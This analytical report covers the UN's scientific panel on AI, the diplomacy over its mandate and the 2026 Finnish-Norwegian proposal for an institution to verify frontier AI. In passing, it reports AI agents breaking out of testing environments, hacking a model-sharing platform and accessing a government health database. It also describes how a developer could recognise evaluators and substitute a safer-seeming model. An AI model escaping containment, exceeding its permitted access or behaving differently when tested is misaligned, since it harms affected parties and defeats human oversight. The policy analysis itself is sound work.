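The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts who summarise research on artificial intelligence for the United Nations. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, together with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies and campaign groups where the panel presents its report. Two years earlier, the UN Secretary-General had suggested a body much closer to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The United States opposed even the more limited panel, but it has no veto in the Assembly, and most of its allies voted in favour.

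### From inspectors to advisers

In the summer of 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres suggested an agency modelled on the IAEA to monitor AI and verify that countries used it peacefully. That October he set up an advisory board of about 38 experts to consider what the UN should do. By the following spring the board had conceded that it was too early for such an agency, according to *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024). At a briefing for governments on 25 March 2024, it proposed a scientific panel that would report every six months and warn of risks early. It also proposed an annual meeting on policy, a small AI office in the UN secretariat, and a global fund starting with $10 billion.

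President Joe Biden's administration thought this was still too much. In a confidential paper for other governments, which Lynch saw, it called proposals for any new "processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature. It argued that nobody had yet shown what existing UN agencies could not do. The Food and Agriculture Organization could look at AI and food security, for example, and the World Meteorological Organization at AI and weather forecasting. The administration also doubted that a panel could reach consensus on technical questions, and it did not want the UN at the centre of work that involved companies and scientists as well as governments.

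The point about duplication had some support inside the UN. Diplomats told Lynch that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which hosts an annual AI forum, and UNESCO, which has written ethical guidelines for AI, felt they were already doing what the Secretary-General's technology envoy proposed. But neither agency had the job of assessing AI as a whole. The doubt about consensus was weaker, because a panel can report that experts disagree, and governments may find that more useful than a forced agreement.

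The United States also wanted to protect its own resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which the General Assembly had adopted in March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors. The confidential paper warned other governments not to read that resolution as a call for new agencies.

The paper responded to proposals that already left out inspectors, so American resistance does not easily explain why the board gave up on them. The board may have guessed what the major powers would refuse, as Humphrey did when he drafted the powers of a High Commissioner for Human Rights. In 2024 there was also no AI equivalent of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for inspectors to verify compliance with.

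The plan for a panel went ahead despite the American objections. The advisory board recommended it again in its final report in September 2024, and that month the Assembly included it in the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on technology. But an early draft of the compact had already cut the fund's starting target to $100 million, one per cent of what the board had asked for.

### The drafts of 2025

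The compact said only that the panel and the Dialogue would exist, so Costa Rica and Spain, as facilitators, had to negotiate how both would work. According to the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), they consulted governments in January and February 2025 and outside groups on 18 February. They then issued a first text, the "zero draft", and a series of revisions.

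| | Zero draft, March | First revision, May | Second revision, June | Adopted text, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 experts and 40 advisers | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Who chooses them | Secretary-General picks the experts; Assembly elects the advisers | A committee, half elected by states and half picked by the Secretary-General | Secretary-General proposes a closed list; Assembly appoints | Secretary-General proposes a list; Assembly appoints |
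| Reports | Annual report and other "timely" work | Annual report and briefs | Annual "non-prescriptive" report, including briefs | As in June |
| Staff | Secretariat drawing on three named UN bodies | The same three bodies | Support "within existing resources" | As in June |
| What governments negotiate | Nothing; co-chairs write a summary | A declaration | A chapter in the compact's review | "Common understandings" for that review |

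No version let the panel test AI models or question companies, but later drafts narrowed what it could study. Under the zero draft, the panel would assess AI's "capabilities" as well as its opportunities, risks and impacts, and identify "model biases". The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), which represents businesses, asked the facilitators to make clear that the panel would not do new research, and to delete the reference to biases. By May the wording was "synthesising and analysing existing research", and the references to biases and capabilities had been removed, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by CADE, a project that helps campaign groups follow digital policy. This sequence does not prove that the ICC persuaded anyone, and the ICC had not asked for "capabilities" to be removed. There was also a fair case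 for limiting the panel to existing research, since a part-time panel without laboratories would probably do poor experiments.

The word "non-prescriptive", which appeared in June, means that the panel may explain what research implies for policy but may not tell governments what to do. The UN's climate panel works under much the same restriction, and its findings have still influenced several treaties.

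The method of appointment changed with each of the first three drafts. GPD's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), a commentary by a human rights organisation, praised the appointment committee in the May draft and complained that the June version gave states too much control. The complaint is only partly convincing, because states would also have elected half of the May committee. Under the final arrangement, governments vote on candidates chosen by the Secretary-General. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* allowed individuals to nominate themselves with a form and a short CV.

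GPD's criticism was better supported on participation in the Dialogue. It found that the May draft gave outside groups a role throughout, but the June draft reduced this to a single plenary segment. The adopted text kept one plenary meeting for everybody, with a segment for senior officials, but it also provides for thematic discussions.

Later drafts restored some of the panel's safeguards and powers. The second revision (UN, 2025), published in early June, only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The third revision (UN, 2025) made disclosure compulsory again and restored the panel's right to form working groups and consult outside experts. It also limited each nationality to two members. The limit was removed in July and restored in the adopted text. The United States can therefore hold at most 5 per cent of the seats, regardless of its share of the leading AI companies,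 and the same limit applies to China.

The facilitators were less successful in keeping a political result for the Dialogue. As late as 17 July, the fourth revision from the UN (2025) provided for negotiations on a declaration about priorities for governing AI. The final text replaced these with "consultations" on "common understandings". CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* called this the most significant change from the July draft. States could have cited a declaration against each other, but it is unclear what form the common understandings will take.

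The drafts do not record who asked for each change. According to GPD, the Group of 77 and China, speaking for developing countries, said in June that they could not support the text as it stood. They wanted governments to keep the leading role, and they wanted the new bodies to help poorer countries build their own AI policies. The later drafts have much longer passages on this help, so the Group probably got some of what it wanted. The United States' role in the narrowing is harder to trace.

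### Leaving out military AI

The exclusion of military AI grew stricter during the talks. The zero draft's instructions to the panel did not mention military AI. In early June the preamble described the compact as an agreement about the non-military domain, and later that month it added that the resolution "does not touch" military uses. The final version, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), limits all work by the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI.

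Governments had a respectable reason to exclude military AI from the panel's work, because they already discuss weapons in separate disarmament forums. But hospitals, police forces and armies can often use the same AI system, and GPD warned that the panel might have to ignore systems with clear consequences for human rights. If researchers published a study of software that finds weaknesses in computer networks, the panel could presumably describe what criminals might do with it, but it is unclear whether it could describe what an army might do.

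The other forums have not filled the gap. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both voted against an Assembly resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, but now said the resolution risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". In November 2026 governments postponed a UN discussion of rules for AI weapons until 2028, according to the Russian news report *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (72news.ru, 2026).

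### One adoption and one vote

The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 26 August 2025, and the European Union's speaker welcomed the consensus. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it, the UN reported. The United States was therefore willing to oppose a resolution alone, but it did not ask for a vote on the AI text.

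President Donald Trump's administration had objected to international governance of AI before the UN launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the administration complained that international bodies favoured burdensome rules and were open to Chinese influence. On 24 September, the day before the launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, includes both statements. The United States stayed away from the launch, but Microsoft and Meta took part.

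The United States had another opportunity to oppose the panel when Guterres's list of 40 proposed members came before the Assembly on 12 February 2026. It requested a recorded vote, and the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The vote showed that the United States was isolated, but another 72 member states did not take part, so it is weak evidence of broad enthusiasm for the panel.

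The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". According to the UN's account of the meeting, she argued that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. AP (2026) reported that she also objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members, and said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

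The panel may only summarise research and may not prescribe policy, so it cannot regulate companies or take authority away from governments. The charge of overreach is therefore hard to defend as a description of the panel, but it makes more sense as an objection to what might follow. The panel's reports go to a Dialogue whose co-chairs are supposed to look for common understandings, and those feed into the review of the compact. A government that wants no international rules on AI has some reason to object at the start of this process, when objecting is easy. The High Commissioner for Human Rights, for example, was given a generally worded mandate that later served as the basis for a report China had certainly not agreed to.

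The worry about authoritarian influence also had some basis. The panel has two Chinese members and one Russian, and in the debate China urged it to treat help for developing countries as a "core issue". But the panel also has two Americans, all members serve as individuals, and no country can have more than two. CSIS argued that American withdrawal gives China more room to lead, which the United States says it wants to prevent.

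Guterres answered the complaint about transparency by explaining that more than 2,600 people had applied and that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office had reviewed the candidates. This was much more open than most UN appointments, but all three reviewers were UN bodies and the Secretary-General made the final choice, so a government sceptical of the UN still had to trust its judgement. Britain voted for the list but asked the panel to publish its rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

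Other governments mostly regretted that there had been a vote. Uruguay said so on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, as did Mexico, which objected in particular to a vote on the whole list. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the Russian expert on the list, Andrei Neznamov. Its delegate said that he had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly was voting on all 40 people together, so Ukraine could not reject only him.

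### What the panel can do

The members began their three-year terms on the day of the vote. They first met in person in Madrid in April 2026, after Spain offered to host them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its appointment. The UN's climate panel usually takes more than five years over a full assessment, which would be far too slow for AI. The AI panel must produce a report every year, present it to the Dialogue, and brief the Assembly up to twice a year.

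Suppose a company announces that its new model cannot help anyone make a dangerous virus. The panel can compare the company's published tests with work by independent researchers and say whether the evidence supports the claim. It cannot demand a copy of the model, run its own tests or require the company to release results it has kept private. If nobody outside the company has published anything, the panel can only report that the evidence is missing, which would be useful to know but would not settle whether the model was safe.

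The panel learns how companies behave mainly from what they and others choose to publish, and it does no verification. It therefore hardly meets the definition of a monitoring body, and it is not an AI audit body. In 2026 Finland and Norway called for an international institution that would carry out verification for frontier AI.

The panel is difficult to obstruct because, unlike prison inspectors or France's satellite agency, it does not depend on access that a government can refuse. Its 40 members can read scientific papers, including American ones, even if the United States opposes the panel. Costa Rica and Spain ended up with a panel that needs little from the United States, which is Gruber's condition for going ahead without a major power. However, CSIS doubted that a process without the leading AI country would matter much in the near term.

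The Secretary-General has to support the panel and the Dialogue from existing resources, while the UN is cutting its budget and waiting for the United States and China to pay their dues. The resolution invites voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, and donors must make them public. This rule is sensible because the companies with the most to give also make the products the panel writes about, but it only identifies the donors.

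Early drafts of the resolution said the Assembly would review the panel during the session that opens in September 2027. From the third revision on, the text said the Assembly may decide on the "continuation" of the panel's terms of reference. This is less dangerous than the need for yearly renewal, which ended the Yemen experts' work, because the resolution doesn't say the panel will close if the Assembly does nothing. But it gives opponents a date to prepare for, well over a year before the members' terms end in February 2029.

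### Russia's resolution in support of the panel

In November 2026 Russia asked the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, to approve a resolution supporting the panel and the Dialogue. *Зампостпреда при ООН*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. The committee approved the draft on 24 November by 79 votes to 57. Both the European Union, which had welcomed the panel in February, and the United States, which had not, opposed it.

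The draft endorsed the panel, but it also affirmed the UN's central role in coordinating the discussion of AI and called for technology transfer, stronger "digital sovereignty" and a narrower gap between rich and poor countries. The vote therefore does not show a collapse in support for the panel. According to *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), by the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the draft as a way for governments to take stock of the first year. He said critics had accused Russia of creating a parallel process, quoting selectively from the Dialogue co-chairs' summary and paying too much attention to open-source technology, and that Russia had removed the most disputed passages.

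Those changes did not satisfy the opponents. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports their reasons. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before substantive discussions had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United States complained that the draft favoured some technologies over others, and Britain said that the vote itself proved the lack of consensus.

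The procedural objection has some force. The 2025 resolution assigned the search for common understandings to the co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York in 2027. If the Assembly adopts Russia's text first, the text's supporters can cite it in the consultations as language the Assembly has already agreed. But the Assembly may discuss its own bodies at any time, and many governments had their own reasons to vote yes. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China among those in favour. A country without large AI companies would want access to the technology even without Russian encouragement. Mexico voted in favour but asked everyone to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue, a concern close to the EU's. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for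 poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the second Dialogue.

Russia's motives can only be inferred. It may have wanted to help developing countries, to influence the 2027 talks, or to show Western governments voting against a popular cause, and one resolution could do all three. Its diplomats' later statements fit the last motive best. Chumakov accused Western states of using pretexts to delay important decisions. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented the result as a win for countries that did not want a few states and corporations dictating to them. This shifted blame to Western governments, which had made that easier by objecting mainly to procedure. Chumakov denied that Moscow had set out to split the consensus on AI.

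Reports of the abstentions differ. The Russian outlets give 42, while EconoTimes gives 47 and attributes the figures to a UN press release. The higher number would mean that 183 states took part, which matches the turnout in two other votes in the committee that day (183 and 184). But EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a trade resolution at the same meeting, so somebody may have copied the wrong figure. The official list of votes that the UN compiles for the committee should settle the matter. Either way, Russia's share of the votes that counted was the same:

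*79 ÷ (79 + 57) = 79 ÷ 136 ≈ 58 per cent*

This was enough in the committee. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December 2026, and would pass it if every state voted as it had in the committee. Opponents could force a tie by persuading 11 supporters to switch sides or 22 abstaining states to vote no. If they instead convinced a majority to treat the draft as an "important question", Russia would need two-thirds of the 136 votes, or 91, which is 12 more than it won in November.

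## The 2026 proposal for an international institution to verify frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly in New York, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published an appeal for tighter control of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They asked governments to consider an international institution that could help verify whether these models are safe. Such an institution would go well beyond the UN's scientific panel, which can only summarise research. Two days later the United States told the Security Council that it opposed new global structures for AI. By late November 32 states and the European Commission had signed the appeal, but its supporters had only planned expert talks about an institution.

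### Three requests

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders ask companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have "sufficient access to assess risks". They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

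Agreeing to explore an institution commits a government to very little. The leaders did not say who would draft a mandate, who would pay for the institution or when governments should decide. "Enable verification" is also vague, since it could mean that the institution sends its own inspectors to companies or that it only approves the outside evaluators companies hire. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the leaders did not specify any thresholds either.

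If governments chose as a threshold the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help, the institution would need a standard test for it. Somebody would have to run the test on each new model, and the company would have to let them. The institution could call a meeting only after that, and the leaders did not say what states would do once they had met.

The weak wording allowed governments as different as those of Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to sign the same text. Ireland's modest request of 1958 eventually led to nuclear inspections, under a treaty the superpowers came to want. France's proposed satellite agency, which they never wanted, got no further than a study.

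Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison is awkward for the sponsors because the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the nuclear powers from inspection. An AI institution with a similar exemption would leave out the United States and China and inspect mostly countries with no frontier models.

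The leaders addressed their request to UN member states but did not say that the institution should belong to the UN, although some newspapers reported that they did. They did not explain why they left this open, but they may have wanted to keep the support of governments that disagree about the UN. An institution outside the UN could have voting rules chosen by its founders and would not depend on the UN's shrinking budget, but it would have less legitimacy with countries that had no part in founding it. The IAEA is a compromise, since it has its own statute, members and budget but reports to the UN.

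### Who signed

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined by the launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Spain and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan, who had proposed an agency for biological safety in 2020, also signed.

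The list included none of the five permanent members of the Security Council, nor India or Japan. The British prime minister preferred to develop safety standards in the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). The same article suggested that France might be holding back because it wanted to lead an initiative of its own. President Emmanuel Macron launched one in November, which made that explanation more plausible.

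By 20 November the number of signatories had risen to 32 states and the European Commission, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), a UN News report carried by Global Issues. The UN did not name the signatories, so France, which had not signed by 24 September, may have signed since. France praised the call in its own declaration in November, but this does not amount to signing it.

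### The American answer

President Donald Trump called AI "superintelligence" in his address to the Assembly on 22 September. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his call to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping. A year earlier, Trump had offered the Assembly an AI system to verify the ban on biological weapons, but he evidently did not want anyone to verify AI itself.

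France used its presidency of the Security Council to convene ministers on 23 September. This was the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an article from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. France argued that the subject belonged in the Council because AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons.

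Recent events helped the case for the proposal. The UN's scientific panel had just described how OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". A News reported that he called his country "the leader in frontier superintelligence", said it had already acted to keep development safe, and saw no reason to pause or to add "new global governance structures". He said Americans' own representatives would regulate AI for them, and that other countries should do the same for their people.

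His point about accountability deserves an answer, because American voters can remove the legislators who regulate American companies but could not remove the governing board of an international institution. Countries without frontier companies would also lose little by voting to slow down the countries that have them. The call mentions verification and not control, but states that met because a model had crossed a threshold would presumably discuss restricting it.

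The argument is weaker for harm that crosses borders. Australians cannot vote in American elections, yet an American company's agent got into their government's database. Australia can pass its own laws, as Kratsios advised, and companies will probably obey them to keep their Australian customers, but a small country has much less bargaining power.

Washington's alternative was a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, which technology executives accepted when they met Trump in September, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A voluntary code can take effect much faster than a treaty, but foreign governments cannot check whether the companies follow it.

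### China's position

The Center on International Cooperation describes the American and Chinese positions in the Council as opposites. China has long argued that AI rules should come from the UN, where every state has a vote, and not from small groups of rich countries. The argument is reasonable, and it also suits China's government, which can usually count on many developing countries' votes. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. Its announced aims were to spread the benefits of AI and coordinate national rules, and did not include inspecting models.

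China seems comfortable with universal bodies that advise governments and share technology. It supported both the UN's scientific panel and Russia's later resolution on it, but was not among the first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call. That support does not amount to an offer to let foreign evaluators test Chinese models, and China might well suspect such evaluators of spying, since it already faces American controls on advanced chips.

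If the United States dropped its objections, China might raise serious ones of its own. In the talks on biological weapons, the American refusal in 2001 meant that other governments with doubts did not have to say whether they would accept inspectors.

### Would an American–Chinese deal help?

The two countries have also made what the Center on International Cooperation calls a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents". The United States and the Soviet Union made similar agreements in 1971 and 1972, on nuclear accidents and on encounters between their warships. Each country promised to warn the other or to avoid dangerous behaviour, and neither had to admit inspectors. A similar AI agreement would be useful if, for example, an American company's agents accidentally broke into Chinese computers and Beijing had to decide whether it was under attack. It would not let either government check whether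 the other's companies had tested their models properly.

Such a deal may or may not make a wider institution more likely. Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union led to nuclear inspections because they needed the other countries that might have built a bomb to join the treaty. But because they had also agreed to watch each other by satellite, they did not need the agency France proposed.

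Whether the United States and China support an international institution for AI may likewise depend on what they fear most. If they come to fear that dangerous models will spread to other countries or to criminals, they will need other governments to cooperate and may want an institution to organize this. As under the nuclear treaty, it would probably inspect other countries more closely than the two of them. If they mainly fear each other, a direct arrangement between them is enough, and it gives them an answer to critics who say they are doing nothing.

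For now the deal seems more likely to take the place of a wider institution than to lead to one, because the American government has rejected global structures in principle. It could still help the sponsors slightly. If the two countries can agree on what counts as a serious incident, other governments could adopt the same definition for the shared reporting proposed in the call.

### From October to December

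The sponsors and other governments held several meetings that autumn.

| Date | Event | What it offered on an international body |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Finnish and Norwegian call | "Explore" an institution able to "enable verification" |
| 28 October | Online meeting of leaders from 31 countries | Experts to discuss possible international mechanisms |
| 9 November | Paris declaration | "Exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |
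| 12 November | British–Norwegian statement | Look for ways to connect the two countries' initiatives |
| 23 November | Bridgetown summit | A request for a framework within a year, with independent oversight |

The meeting on 28 October followed up on the call. Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026) reported that Romania's foreign minister took part and offered his country's expertise. Støre said afterwards that everyone agreed governments could not ignore the warnings about AI. Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reported that experts from interested states would next study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. Earlier expert talks on biological weapons led to negotiations, but those on satellites led to nothing, so this step is weak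 evidence of what the sponsors will do next.

Macron's meeting on 9 November produced a longer text, which the Dutch government published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026). Nine states signed it at first. Five of them (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had signed the September call, while the other four (France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone) had not been among the call's first signatories. Nine companies also signed the declaration, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Finland and Norway had not invited companies to sign their text.

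The Paris text is firmer than the call in some respects. Its signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. Developers committed to disclosing known risks and to having ways of shutting their models down. But the September proposal for an institution that could enable verification became only a possible "cooperation mechanism", mentioned in a passage on reporting incidents, and the signatories had not yet decided whether it would help. National authorities would oversee the companies, with independent evaluators. The wording may have been softened to get the companies or Japan to sign, though this is a guess without the drafts. Japan's prime minister stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the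 AI* (2026).

The US Treasury secretary attended, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), but the United States did not sign. The secretary's attendance suggests that the United States is willing to discuss AI risks in a small group that includes its own companies, which is more than it has offered at the UN.

Three days later Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their initiatives could "reinforce cooperation across multilateral fora", according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The agreement matters mainly because Britain will chair the G20. Norway can use it to bring the September proposal to a government that did not sign it at the launch.

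Secretary-General António Guterres and Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados then held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. She also wanted small states to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, as "a condition of the sale", according to UN News in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That condition is close to what Kratsios recommended, since each country would protect itself, but it depends on companies agreeing to sell on those terms.

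Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had said before the summit that countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Guterres had also scaled back his ambitions since 2023, when he suggested an agency modelled on the IAEA. He leaves office at the end of December 2026 and plans to recommend the issue to his successor, who will need some goodwill from Washington. The deadline Guterres set will fall in the successor's first year.

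### Where could governments negotiate an institution?

The sponsors have at least five options.

| Forum | How it decides | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Nine of fifteen votes and no veto | The United States can veto |
| General Assembly | A majority, or two-thirds on important questions | It cannot compel states or companies to give access |
| G7 | Consensus | China is not a member, and the United States takes the chair in 2027 |
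| G20 | Consensus | The United States, China and Russia would all have to agree |
| Coalition of willing states | Members choose the rule | Most frontier developers are in countries outside it |

The Security Council is the only UN body that could bind every country. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, by a former official of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), argued that the Council should have considered the Finnish and Norwegian proposal in September. A discussion would have had little downside, but after Kratsios's speech the United States would almost certainly have vetoed a resolution. The article also noted that many Council members did not want to intrude on the work of other UN bodies.

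A majority in the UN General Assembly could create an institution over American objections, just as a majority approved the scientific panel's members over such objections. But unlike the panel, a verification institution would need access to models, and the United States and China would have to pay much of its cost if it were funded from the UN's regular budget.

The G7 discussed AI with company leaders at Évian in June 2026, and Macron presented his November meeting as a continuation of those talks. The G7 is a convenient forum for talking to American companies, but any institution it founded would begin without China.

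The G20 includes both countries and offers a promising precedent. When Britain last hosted the group, in London in 2009 during the financial crisis, the leaders agreed to set up the Financial Stability Board without a treaty. The board develops standards for banks and reviews whether its members follow them. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said he will put AI at the front of Britain's 2027 presidency. However, the United States wanted the board in 2009, and because the G20 works by consensus, it can block any equivalent for AI by refusing to agree.

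### What happened to the autonomous weapons talks

In November 2026, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The talks are recent evidence of how consensus works, but they don't show how governments would respond to inspectors of AI companies, because they were about rules for weapons and nobody was proposing a monitoring body.

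Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a treaty to prohibit or restrict such weapons. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. If those 100 all belonged to the convention, they made up about 78 per cent of its 128 members, more than a two-thirds rule would require.

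But they could not outvote anyone. Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and the final session ran past four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The sponsors had asked for treaty negotiations, but the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding.

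Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for obstruction that week, though most of their complaints were about Russia's behaviour, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV (2026). The report said the United States and other leading developers of AI weapons also wanted fewer restrictions. Russia's visible tactics probably drew attention away from governments that wanted the same result. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, did not single out a country, but complained that "diplomats are very slow". The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the mandate a "concrete result". As chair he had reason to say so, but he also had a point, because the talks might have ended with no mandate.

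Consensus at least keeps the states with the weapons in the talks, but supporters of a treaty can point to the bans on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In both cases a group of governments left this convention's talks and wrote a treaty elsewhere. The United States, Russia and China never joined either one, but well over 100 countries did.

### Going ahead without Washington

A group of willing states could found an institution for AI in the same way, but making it useful without American and Chinese companies would be harder. Countries that ban landmines can destroy their own, whereas most of the call's signatories have no frontier models to submit for testing.

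The IPS Journal article argues that governments can move quickly when they want to. Its examples include the International Energy Agency, founded after the oil shock of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Both are good evidence that a new body doesn't always need ten years of talks, but the United States helped found both. The other example is an OECD agreement on taxing multinational companies, which included a 15 per cent minimum tax. The article says the tax unravelled when Trump withdrew from it in 2025.

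Some critics think the effort is misdirected. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, said that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the European Union and the United States should enforce their existing laws, with large fines or prison for executives. The history of other monitoring bodies supports him on timing. But governments can negotiate an agreement while enforcing existing laws, and European or American enforcement would do little for countries that lack both the laws and the staff to test a model.

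AI companies want customers in the signatory countries. In his message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron suggested making market access conditional on accepting the Paris principles. The Financial Action Task Force works partly in this way, because banks become wary of countries on its public lists. If the European Union and countries such as Canada, Australia and Japan set such a condition together, companies might accept independent evaluation even if the American government opposed it. The American government could retaliate, however, and Trump has already threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies.

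## Access to AI models: what an audit body would need and who can refuse it

An AI audit body would need access to models, records and computers that mostly belong to companies. Anyone with an account can question a commercial chatbot, but only the developer can let an inspector test an unreleased model or read the minutes of the meeting that approved it. The government of the country where the company is headquartered can forbid this even if the company is willing. In 2026 the United States barred foreigners from two American models for almost three weeks, and later reportedly asked two companies to withhold new models from British testers.

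### What inspectors could see

| Access | What it can establish | What it misses | What it exposes | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public queries | How a released model behaves | Unreleased models, and abilities that safeguards hide | Little that customers cannot already see | Normally nobody's |
| Unreleased models | Dangerous abilities, before the public has the model | Models the company does not submit | Weak points in the safeguards | The company's, and the host government's if it objects |
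| Internal records | Whether staff followed the company's own safety rules | Whatever staff did not write down or hand over | Trade secrets and security arrangements | The company's, and the host government's for restricted material |
| Model weights | Hidden abilities and behaviour | How the company uses the model, and its other models | The whole model, if someone steals it | Both |
| Data centres and chip records | Roughly how much computing took place | What the computing was for, and secret sites | Capacity, layout and customers | The owner's, and that of the country where the site is |

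A tester limited to public queries sees only a model's inputs and outputs. If the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, the tester often can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or its safety training is blocking the answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of questions can leave too few answers for a reliable result. A dishonest company might also recognise the tester's account and substitute a better-behaved model, much as Volkswagen cheated with diesel cars that detected emissions tests. However, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that recognising a test may be difficult.

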